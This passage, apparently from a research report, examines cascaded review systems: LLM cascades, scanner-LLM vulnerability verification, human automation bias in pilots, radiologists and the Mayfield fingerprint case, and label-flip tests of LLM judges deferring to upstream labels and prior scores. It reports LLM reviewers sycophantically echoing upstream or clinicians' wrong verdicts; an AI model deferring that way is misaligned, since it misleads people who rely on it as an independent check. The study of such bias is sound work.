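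*Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) tested chains on 11 datasets, giving each classifier the earlier classifiers' predictions as training inputs instead of the true labels. The share of individual labels that were wrong fell significantly on eight datasets, but the share of cases with at least one wrong label rose significantly on six and fell on only one. The modified chain sometimes does worse partly because predictions are noisier than true labels, which can make the relationship between labels harder to learn.

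To save time, that study used predictions from models that had seen the cases in training. It reports that this worked almost as well as using held-out cases, and notes that simple methods such as logistic regression hardly change when one example is left out. The shortcut would be riskier with a large neural network, which can memorise far more.

Even proper out-of-fold predictions only show how the upstream model performs on new cases that resemble the old ones. If fraudsters change their methods and the model's accuracy drops from 85 to 70 percent, a weight of 1.7 is too high again. The weight is also an average, so if the upstream model is right about 95 percent of English posts and 60 percent of Tagalog ones, a reviewer that learns one weight for both will trust it too little on English posts and too much on Tagalog ones. Out-of-fold predictions also don't make the two models' errors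 conditionally independent.

Improving the upstream model can also cause errors downstream. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes *correction cascades*, in which engineers train a second model to make small corrections to the first, and perhaps a third to correct the second. Each model adapts to the errors of the one before. Suppose the first model's scores run high, so that only half of the cases scored 0.8 are bad, and the second model has learned to treat 0.8 as an even chance. If the first team fixes its scores without telling anyone, 80 percent of cases scored 0.8 will be bad, but the second model will still treat them as an even chance. Sculley and colleagues call the result an "improvement deadlock", because making one component more accurate can make the whole system worse. They suggest building the correction into the first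 model, or keeping a frozen copy of its output until someone has checked the new version.

A prompt can create the same dependence without any training. For example, the designers of the Bitcoin pipeline would have to revisit the pipeline's threshold for a high score whenever they recalibrated the detector. A general-purpose reviewer also hasn't been trained to weigh scores from its particular upstream model. How much it relies on a score depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt, so out-of-fold predictions can help only if a team trains the reviewer on them.

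### Small models that pass hard cases to large ones

Many systems now run a small language model first and call a larger one only when the small one seems unsure. These are also cascades, but they pass on cases because the first model is uncertain, not because it suspects a problem. The larger model typically answers the question afresh. A case's arrival suggests that it is difficult but does not favour either verdict, so the larger model has less to defer to than it would in a queue of flagged cases. The danger is that nobody reviews the small model's confident mistakes.

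Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It passes the 200 questions it is least confident about to a large model, which answers 90 percent of whatever it receives correctly. If the small model's confidence is informative, those 200 questions might include 150 of its mistakes. The system then makes 70 errors, 50 from the small model and 20 from the large one. If its confidence is uninformative, they include only 40 of its mistakes, and the system makes 180 errors even though the large model handles the same number of questions.

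Which of these a real system resembles depends on the model and on how the system measures confidence. One common measure is *token entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the average token entropy of its small models was close to zero for both right and wrong answers across five datasets, so no threshold could separate them. In contrast, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that confidence separated easy from hard cases well enough to be useful in educational assessment. A cascade that started with a Claude Haiku model matched the large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. A GPT Nano model's confidence was also informative, but the model was so underconfident that it passed 47 percent of decisions to the large model, which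 lost most of the savings.

Designers have tried several ways to work around unreliable confidence. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) asks several small models the same question and calls the large one if their answers differ in meaning. This catches mistakes that vary from model to model, but not mistakes they share. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) first adjusts each model's confidence to match its actual accuracy on 100 sample cases. If the larger model is still too uncertain, it gives no answer and leaves the decision to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate among the answers the small model keeps. The guarantee holds for one task at a time, because a threshold that works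 on one task may fail on another.

### One verdict for many cases

An upstream tool can also determine what counts as a single case. Sun, Yao and colleagues studied this in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (2026) using Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that sends attack-like requests to a website and checks the responses for signs of weakness. They built 200 test cases, 87 with a real vulnerability and 113 without, on two deliberately insecure practice websites. Burp flagged 91 of them, 70 correctly and 21 wrongly. It then grouped the flagged requests by web address into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false positives were in about five alerts that also contained real vulnerabilities.

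A reviewer that gives one verdict per alert can't remove those false positives without also discarding the real vulnerabilities in the same alert. Sun and colleagues tried six language models with several prompts, and none removed more than nine of the 21. They then re-sent each request, showed the reviewer the new response and asked for a separate verdict on each. The case-by-case results below are for one model, GLM-4. The tailored prompt told it where to look for evidence on each kind of page.

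| Method | Real vulnerabilities kept (of 70) | False positives removed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 70 | 0 |
| One verdict per alert, highest removal | 45 | 9 |
| One verdict per request | 48 | 10 |
| One verdict per request, tailored prompt | 54 | 10 |

Regardless of these numbers, a reviewer that judges requests one by one could always give every request in a group the same verdict, so it can match any result of group review and also reach results that group review can't. Whether an actual reviewer does better has to be tested, and 21 false positives are too few to settle it. The tailored prompt's advantage over the ordinary one was not statistically significant either. But when Sun and colleagues kept the model and prompt the same and changed only the grouping, separate verdicts still did better.

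The problem was worse with a second scanner, OWASP ZAP, which groups its findings differently. It produced 27 false positives, 26 of them in groups that also contained between 4 and 19 real vulnerabilities. Rejecting a whole group to remove any of the 27 would also have discarded at least one real vulnerability. Reviewing each request separately removed eight false positives and kept 48 of the 55 real vulnerabilities.

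Separate verdicts did not make GLM-4 a good reviewer. With the tailored prompt it overturned 26 of Burp's 91 findings (29 percent), so it was not copying the scanner, but 16 of those 26 were real vulnerabilities. Among suspected SQL injections, attacks that slip commands into a website's database, it rejected 10 of 12 false positives and also 13 of 18 real vulnerabilities, which is not far from rejecting everything. It removed none of the nine false positives in the other three categories. Its verdict depended heavily on the type of alert, which the scanner had already supplied, and much less on whether the finding was real.

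Sun and colleagues suggest that a database error message can look the same whether an attack worked or a harmless request contained a fragment of SQL. The text of a web page also can't show whether an injected script would run, so they recommend opening the page in a browser. In their tests with the ordinary prompt, GLM-4 removed ten false positives when it was given fresh responses from the website, but only seven when it was given the responses that the scanner had saved.

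## Automation bias in human reviewers

Pilots, doctors and fingerprint examiners checked machine output long before language models existed, and psychologists began studying their mistakes in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft. They attribute the bias to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means relying on the machine's output when they should be examining the evidence themselves.

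Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A reviewer in a pipeline would make an omission error by passing a bad case because the upstream model rated it low risk, and a commission error by upholding the model's false alarm.

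### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who used a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

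Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Deferring to an upstream model can be the right choice when it is better informed, but these students could have checked the directives by looking at a gauge.

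The aid still improved overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events where it worked properly, but about six fewer on the other 12, a drop that an average over all events would have hidden.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no difference, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Showing the word "Verify" beside every directive didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must check. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

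### Doctors reading beside a machine

The closest human equivalent of a label-flip test comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They showed a rating, supposedly from an AI system, beside each image. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

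| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These rates, applied to the 40 mammograms, give about 62 percent correct for the inexperienced radiologists and 71 percent for the very experienced ones. The suggested ratings were right 70 percent of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every rating, and the very experienced ones barely improved on the system they were checking.

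The table doesn't isolate the effect of deference, because the right and wrong ratings accompanied different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong ratings may have been harder to read. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how the radiologists performed without AI. But difficulty alone would not explain why inexperienced radiologists moved further towards ratings that were too high than more experienced ones did.

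In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 7 times in 30, compared with 19 times in 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in 30 both with and without AI.

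The other study, from the University of Nottingham, used cameras to track the eyes of ten mammogram readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the readers working alone found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that an AI tool had missed. Six weeks later, they read the same images with the tool and found 39 percent. Their eyes fixed on the images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly shorter periods. Such small changes in gaze seem unlikely to account for the whole drop, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

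In the Nottingham study, false marks did not increase false alarms. On healthy images that the tool had marked, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with AI and 21 percent without it. The tool also displayed a suspicion score, and a low score beside a mark may have reassured readers. In one example, its highest score for a healthy image was 35 percent, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the patient fell from six to two.

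An aid can also harm good readers while helping weak ones. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without an older kind of computer aid. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* reports that the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers when they used the aid. The six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers. With only six readers, the true loss could plausibly be from 3 to 26 points. The pattern fits the expectation that readers with good evidence of their own can lose more accuracy by following someone else's verdict.

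People defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate under either label. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* notes that sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed the wrong advice. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with an opinion that has already been given.

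*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That half scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other half, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent.

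Both groups received the same advice on the other three cases, so the effect on the altered ones was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. Viewing the advice was optional, but about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better without any.

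Experiments like these contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds harm mainly in small or weakly designed studies. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI support, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. People can also defer too little. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnosis and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92 percent.

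### The Mayfield fingerprint

After bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004, Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI searched a database with the prints of more than 47 million people, and the computer returned a list of similar prints. An examiner named Green decided that the print from the bag belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match, and the head of their unit, Wieners, agreed, as did Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed by the court.

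All four examiners who matched the print to Brandon Mayfield were wrong. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) records that the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6, 2004. On May 19 the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day.

Massey and Wieners knew of the earlier identification. A panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI concluded that this knowledge had "tainted" their reviews, and recommended that verifiers work without knowing the first result. The official review's chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* is more cautious. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two examiners had biased him, but he was not the formal verifier and did not carry out a full examination. The review did not find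 enough evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey. He declined an interview and had left no notes, but colleagues said that he would not let another examiner's conclusion sway him, and he had insisted on seeing Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding.

It also found it significant that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, reached the same conclusion. This is evidence against workplace pressure as the explanation, but the earlier verdict could still have influenced him. He evidently knew the FBI's conclusion, because he later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

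The examiners could also have made the same mistake independently, because the two men's prints were unusually similar. As many as ten features on Daoud's finger had counterparts in roughly the same positions on Mayfield's. A database search makes such coincidences more likely, since it is designed to find the closest prints whether or not the right one is among them. One member of the panel had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved candidates chosen by a computer. Like the later stages of a face detector, the examiners were given harder cases than average because an earlier stage had selected them.

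The clearest evidence of bias concerns Green. Before the search, he had marked seven features of the Madrid print where a ridge ended or forked. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them so that they fitted it better. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five had been right the first time. Green also counted 15 points of agreement with Mayfield, five of which matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. Having a likely answer in front of him changed how Green read the evidence, rather than leading him to ignore it in favour of someone else's verdict.

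Verification might have caught this, but examiners hardly ever disagreed. Wieners had run the unit since 2001 and had never settled a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. An overturn rate of almost zero could mean that the first examiners were careful or that the checks did little. In April, when the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match, the laboratory told the FBI's investigators that it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. It did not ask the Spanish police for their reasons first, and it did not give the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

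### What strengthens or weakens the bias

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that people are most likely to stop monitoring an automated system properly when other tasks compete for their attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in a systematic review of 74 studies, also list heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure as conditions that make the bias worse. Skitka's students worked under such conditions, since they had to keep a joystick moving the whole time.

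Accountability seems to reduce automation bias. Goddard and colleagues list it among the measures that can help, and in Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka's finding is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect students explaining their own behaviour after the fact.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when advice is harder to check. Making advice easy to check is not enough to prevent this, since Skitka's students still deferred with accurate gauges in front of them. Explanations don't reliably help either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the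 loss.

A system's good record encourages people to stop checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey report that operators notice failures less often when a system's reliability has been constant than when it has varied. This makes rare errors particularly dangerous, which is one reason to plant known mistakes among the real cases. However, people can follow an aid without overrating it. The students in Skitka's study thought about 82 percent of the aid's directives were correct, when 94 percent were, though those who thought it erred more often followed fewer wrong directives. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

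Experience protects unevenly against automation bias. The most experienced readers of brain scans ignored false marks, while the most experienced mammogram readers correctly read fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images. Parasuraman and Manzey find the bias in both novices and experts.

### Which causes apply to a language model

The wish to save effort explains much of the automation bias in humans but little of how a language model handles a single prompt. The model processes all the evidence in its prompt whether or not a label accompanies it. If every case starts with a new prompt, the thousandth gets the same treatment as the first. Sánchez draws a similar contrast between doctors, whose reasoning suffers from fatigue and interruptions, and algorithms, which do not tire. Shorter shifts and lighter queues would therefore not help a language model. Language models are more like human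 reviewers when they have to decide whether to gather more evidence. Google's triage agent, for example, stops investigating an alert that it initially rates as low risk, which can produce an omission error without any fatigue.

Unlike a human reviewer, a language model has no job to lose, so it lacks one reason an FBI verifier might have had for not contradicting a colleague. But its training text contains many examples of people deferring to experts and official findings, and training may have rewarded agreement. A prompt that attributes a verdict to a "senior analyst" or a "validated detector" could therefore change the model's answer without any social pressure. Telling the model that someone will audit its work might also change its answer, but the human studies give no reason to expect the same effect as in people.

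A person can grow complacent after a hundred correct flags, or suspicious after ten false ones, because she remembers earlier cases. A language model that starts afresh with each case relies on the label to the same degree until somebody changes the prompt or retrains it.

Green's mistake carries over more directly, because it required only that he have a probable answer in view while interpreting ambiguous evidence, not that he be tired or lazy. A language model that receives an upstream verdict is in a similar position, since everything it writes depends on the whole prompt, including the label. It may describe an unclear transaction as "consistent with layering" (moving money repeatedly to hide its origin) after a high score and as ordinary after a low one. Its final verdict then depends on that description as well as the label. Moving the label to the end of the prompt doesn't prevent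 this, because the model processes the entire prompt before it writes its first word.

People and models can also reinforce each other's errors. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's mistaken preliminary diagnosis may lead a language model to the same answer, which the clinician may then take as confirmation.

Researchers can measure deference more cleanly in a model than in a person. A radiologist who has seen a mammogram with one rating may remember it when it returns with another, which is why the Nottingham team waited six weeks between readings. The trial in Pakistan avoided this problem by giving different advice to different physicians, but differences in their skill added noise. A language model can judge the same case hundreds of times, with either label, with no memory of earlier attempts.

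## The label-flip test and what it shows for scores and labels

The label-flip test changes only the upstream verdict, so anyone who can edit the prompt can run it without access to the model's internals.

### Running the test

The experimenter first saves any search results or summary from another model in the reviewer's prompt and reuses that text word for word, because a new search could return something different. The experimenter then writes three versions of the prompt: one with the label "high risk", one with "low risk" in the same place, and one with no label. The reviewer judges each version several times, starting afresh each time, and the experimenter compares how often it flags the case under each version.

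For *N* cases, where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the evidence in case *i*, the *label effect* is the average difference between the two labelled versions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[P(\text{flag} \mid e_i, \text{high}) - P(\text{flag} \mid e_i, \text{low})\Big]$$

The effect is 0 if the labels make no difference on average. It is 100 percentage points if the reviewer flags every case labelled "high risk" and none labelled "low risk". The version without a label shows how much each label contributes. If a reviewer flags 55 percent of cases with the high-risk label, 45 percent with no label and 40 percent with the low-risk label, the high-risk label adds 10 points and the low-risk label removes 5.

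Repetition matters because some verdicts vary a great deal from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly chose the better of two responses, and its flip rate ranged from 0 percent on some questions to 46 percent on one about coding. Chaughule and colleagues found an even clearer example in RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious Ethereum addresses look. Adding high-risk tags to the prompt changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses, but rerunning identical prompts changed just as many, so the result isn't evidence that the model deferred to the tags.

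An invented example shows how to separate the label's effect from random variation. A reviewer judges 200 alerts twice, once labelled "high risk" and once labelled "low risk". It flags 60 and clears 70 whatever the label, follows the label on 30, and decides the other 40 at random with even odds. It flags about 110 alerts (60 + 30 + 20), or 55%, when the label is "high risk" and about 80 (60 + 20), or 40%, when it is "low risk". The label effect is 15 percentage points.

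The experimenter could instead count the alerts on which the verdict changed. There would be about 50, or 25 percent: the 30 that followed the label and about half of the 40 coin tosses. Showing the *same* label twice would still change about 20 verdicts, or 10 percent. Subtracting this background disagreement gives the same answer as before:

$$25\% - 10\% = 15\%$$

The two methods agree because every change the label caused went in the label's direction. If some changes had gone the other way, they would have cancelled others in the label effect but added to the count, so both measures are worth calculating.

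The experimenter should also calculate the label effect separately for cases that are actually bad and those that are actually harmless. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models that looked for security flaws, keeping the code fixed and varying the text around it. The share of real flaws the models caught rose and fell with the share of sound code they wrongly flagged. The surrounding text changed how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they told flawed code from sound code.

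### What can spoil the comparison

The labelled prompt may differ from the unlabelled one in more than the label. For example, it is longer and reveals that somebody has already looked at the case. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with a placebo, a note of the same length that made no claim about the case. The judges assessed the work of AI agents and could run code and inspect files before deciding. Each judged a piece of work three times without a note and three times with one, and the majority verdict from each set of three counted. A false note that a "domain expert" had already determined the outcome overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that had been correct without it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as the placebo.

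The note's effect also depended on its supposed author, and was largest for a domain expert and smallest for an earlier LLM judge. A test that attributes one label to an expert and the other to a model would therefore measure the effect of the source's prestige as well as the effect of the label.

A reviewer can also appear independent because it already gives nearly every case the same verdict. In the Bitcoin pipeline, one model's verdicts showed no effect from the upstream score under a neutral prompt, but only because that model never flagged a transaction. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had the opposite problem with models that flagged nearly every piece of code, since a false alarm could hardly make them flag more. They switched to a measure that accounts for the direction of the false claim. Another remedy is to choose cases on which the reviewer wavers without a label,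 but the result then applies only to close calls.

Sometimes the label never reaches the reviewer. When Chaughule and colleagues limited the prompt to 2,048 tokens, two models returned no valid verdicts in 720 calls each, whatever score the full prompt contained. An experimenter who counted a missing verdict as "not flagged" would have found a label effect of exactly zero. Saving the prompt as the model received it and counting the missing verdicts would reveal the mistake.

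Freezing the evidence doesn't isolate the label's effect if whoever gathered it had already seen the real verdict. The investigator in the Bitcoin pipeline had seen the scores, which influenced what it looked up. The evidence in both versions of such a prompt still reflects the original score and can offset the effect of the label the experimenter inserts.

The wording of the question also affects what a label-flip test can show. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, gave judges two database entries and another system's decision on whether both described the same thing. The judges rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported that decision. Reversing the decision moved the rating by more than two points in 53 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the data. However, a good judge should rate a correct decision high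 and its opposite low, so a large shift may just mean that the judge is working correctly. The shifts went in mixed directions, which didn't settle whether the judges were deferring to the earlier decision. Asking the reviewer whether the entries match is a better way to measure deference than asking whether the earlier decision was right.

### Prior scores on 20 texts

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a later one, using 192,000 calls to eight models. The models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, which were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of "competent but not exceptional" quality. Each model scored every text 100 times for each combination of three prompts and four levels of randomness in its answers.

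The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second prompt added that the text was a revision. A third added the attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. Every prior score was therefore a fail, as it would be in a system that sends rejected work back for revision and rescores it. The scores were random, so they contained no information about the text.

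The table compares the third prompt with the plain one.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

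Seven of the eight models lowered their scores by more than the choice of texts could easily explain, though the drops for Gemma and the largest Llama were tiny and only just met that standard. The last two changes in the pass rate could be chance. Larger models were not clearly less affected. The two larger Llama models hardly changed their scores while the smallest did, but the two biggest drops came from leading commercial models. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the scores from today's best models would change.

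The effect also varied with the kind of text. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds. Code may give a judge more to check. Brown and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their false notes overturned fewer verdicts on software repairs, which come with tests, than on file-handling tasks. But they did not measure how easy each task was to check.

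A text that scores 5 without a prior score can only go down, so some of the drop could be a ceiling effect. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text with an average score between 3.0 and 4.5 under the plain prompt. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23.

The experiment compares a low prior score with no prior score, so it cannot show whether a passing score would have raised the models' scores. The third prompt also added an attempt number, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the prior score itself. The 192,000 calls measure very precisely how these models treat 20 particular texts, but they don't make those texts more representative.

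### Wrong labels on 441 messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work for the messaging company Infobip, also tested a real review task. An older Llama model had classified 441 items from messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Judged against human labels, it was right on 219 and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then judged the same items with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

For the 222 errors, the earlier label was the Llama model's actual wrong answer. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of them when it did not see that label and 11.3 percent when it did. For the other 219, the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 when shown it.

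In the first group, deference explains only a small part of the agreement between the two models. Without seeing the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the Llama model's exact mistake in 66 percent of the 222 cases, or about 146. Seeing the label raised this to 82 percent, adding about 35 cases. Hiding the label would have prevented only those 35.

The researchers tried two simple remedies. In one, they told the model to work through each criterion step by step before deciding. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores and revision details.

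| Prompt | Llama's errors corrected, without and with the wrong label | Accuracy on the other 219 items, without and with a wrong label | Correct judgments changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step by step | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4.1's verdicts but did not remove the label's influence. GPT-4.1 corrected more of the Llama model's errors but made more mistakes on the other items, and a wrong label still lowered accuracy in both groups. The warning worked better, since a wrong label no longer lowered accuracy on the 219 items, though it still kept GPT-4.1 from correcting some of the Llama model's errors.

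The warning failed on the scoring task. For one summary, the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. Both remedies had raised the score the summary received without a prior score, so it had further to fall. When a prior score was present, the summary averaged 4.04 with the warning and 3.82 with the ordinary prompt, but the warning did not narrow the gap between scores given with and without a prior score. Results from one summary and one model are too limited to explain why the warning helped in one task and not the other, but they are reason enough for a team to test such a warning on its own reviewer before relying on it.

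The researchers did not repeat any test unchanged to measure how often verdicts differ by chance. They used the setting that makes answers least random, but this does not guarantee identical answers, so some of the 17 changed verdicts may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it should move as many verdicts towards the truth as away from it, but accuracy fell by almost eight points.

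### The presence of a score and its size

If a reviewer simply averaged its own opinion with an earlier score, a prior score of 1.0 would lower its verdict more than a prior score of 3.9 would. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing. The text received an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score.

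Kapetanovic and colleagues also examined the probabilities the model assigned to the first digit of its score. Without a prior score, "5" had a probability of 93 percent and "4" had 7 percent. With a prior score, practically all the probability moved to "4", and it made hardly any difference whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this response *threshold-like* because the mere presence of a failing score seems to trigger the change. The smallest Llama model showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger ones showed little or no response.

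With the summary, however, each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27, so a prior score of 3.9 led to a score almost 0.8 higher than a prior score of 1.0 did. The warning removed this dependence but not the overall drop. The drop can evidently occur without the dependence, so a test that varies only the size of the prior score could miss the drop, which is the larger effect.

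Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for the place inside a model where such numbers have their effect. They first measured anchoring with 100 questions, using two methods from psychology. In one, the model has to say whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then has to estimate it. In the other, the prompt mentions an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine, before asking how much a pelican weighs. For the first method, they measured the strength of the effect with the *anchoring index*:

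$$\text{A} = \left|\frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}\right|$$

An index of 0.4 means anchors 1,000 apart produce estimates 400 apart. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question of this kind as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. If the anchor was an irrelevant number, they required the estimate to change by more than 20 percent. By these standards, 22 to 61 percent of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates.

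The researchers then used *causal tracing* on ten anchored questions and a Llama model with 32 layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. They ran the model normally, then with a corrupted input. They repeated the corrupted run, each time restoring the model's internal state at one word and one layer to what it was in the normal run. If the original answer came back, it depended on something in that state. Restoring the state at the anchor's words made a difference only before the middle layers.

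This suggests that the anchor mixes with the rest of the prompt early in processing, before the model works out its answer. If a label in a review prompt behaves the same way, the model would not first form an opinion from the evidence and then adjust it. But ten questions to one small model are weak evidence. The pattern may also not be specific to anchoring, because the state at almost any word of a prompt may matter less in later layers, once the model has passed that word's information on to other words.

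A model that is susceptible to anchors in one task is not necessarily susceptible in another. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Huang and colleagues traced, was anchored on 35 percent of their questions, but it was the only model whose scores did not clearly fall in the experiment with the 20 texts.

Extra reasoning gave mixed results here as well. Huang and colleagues tested two models, and telling them to think carefully did not help. A two-stage prompt, which made the model state a standard for its answer before answering, reduced the share of anchored questions from 35 to 25 percent for Llama but left it at about 40 percent for a Qwen model.

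### Recorded decisions on similar cases

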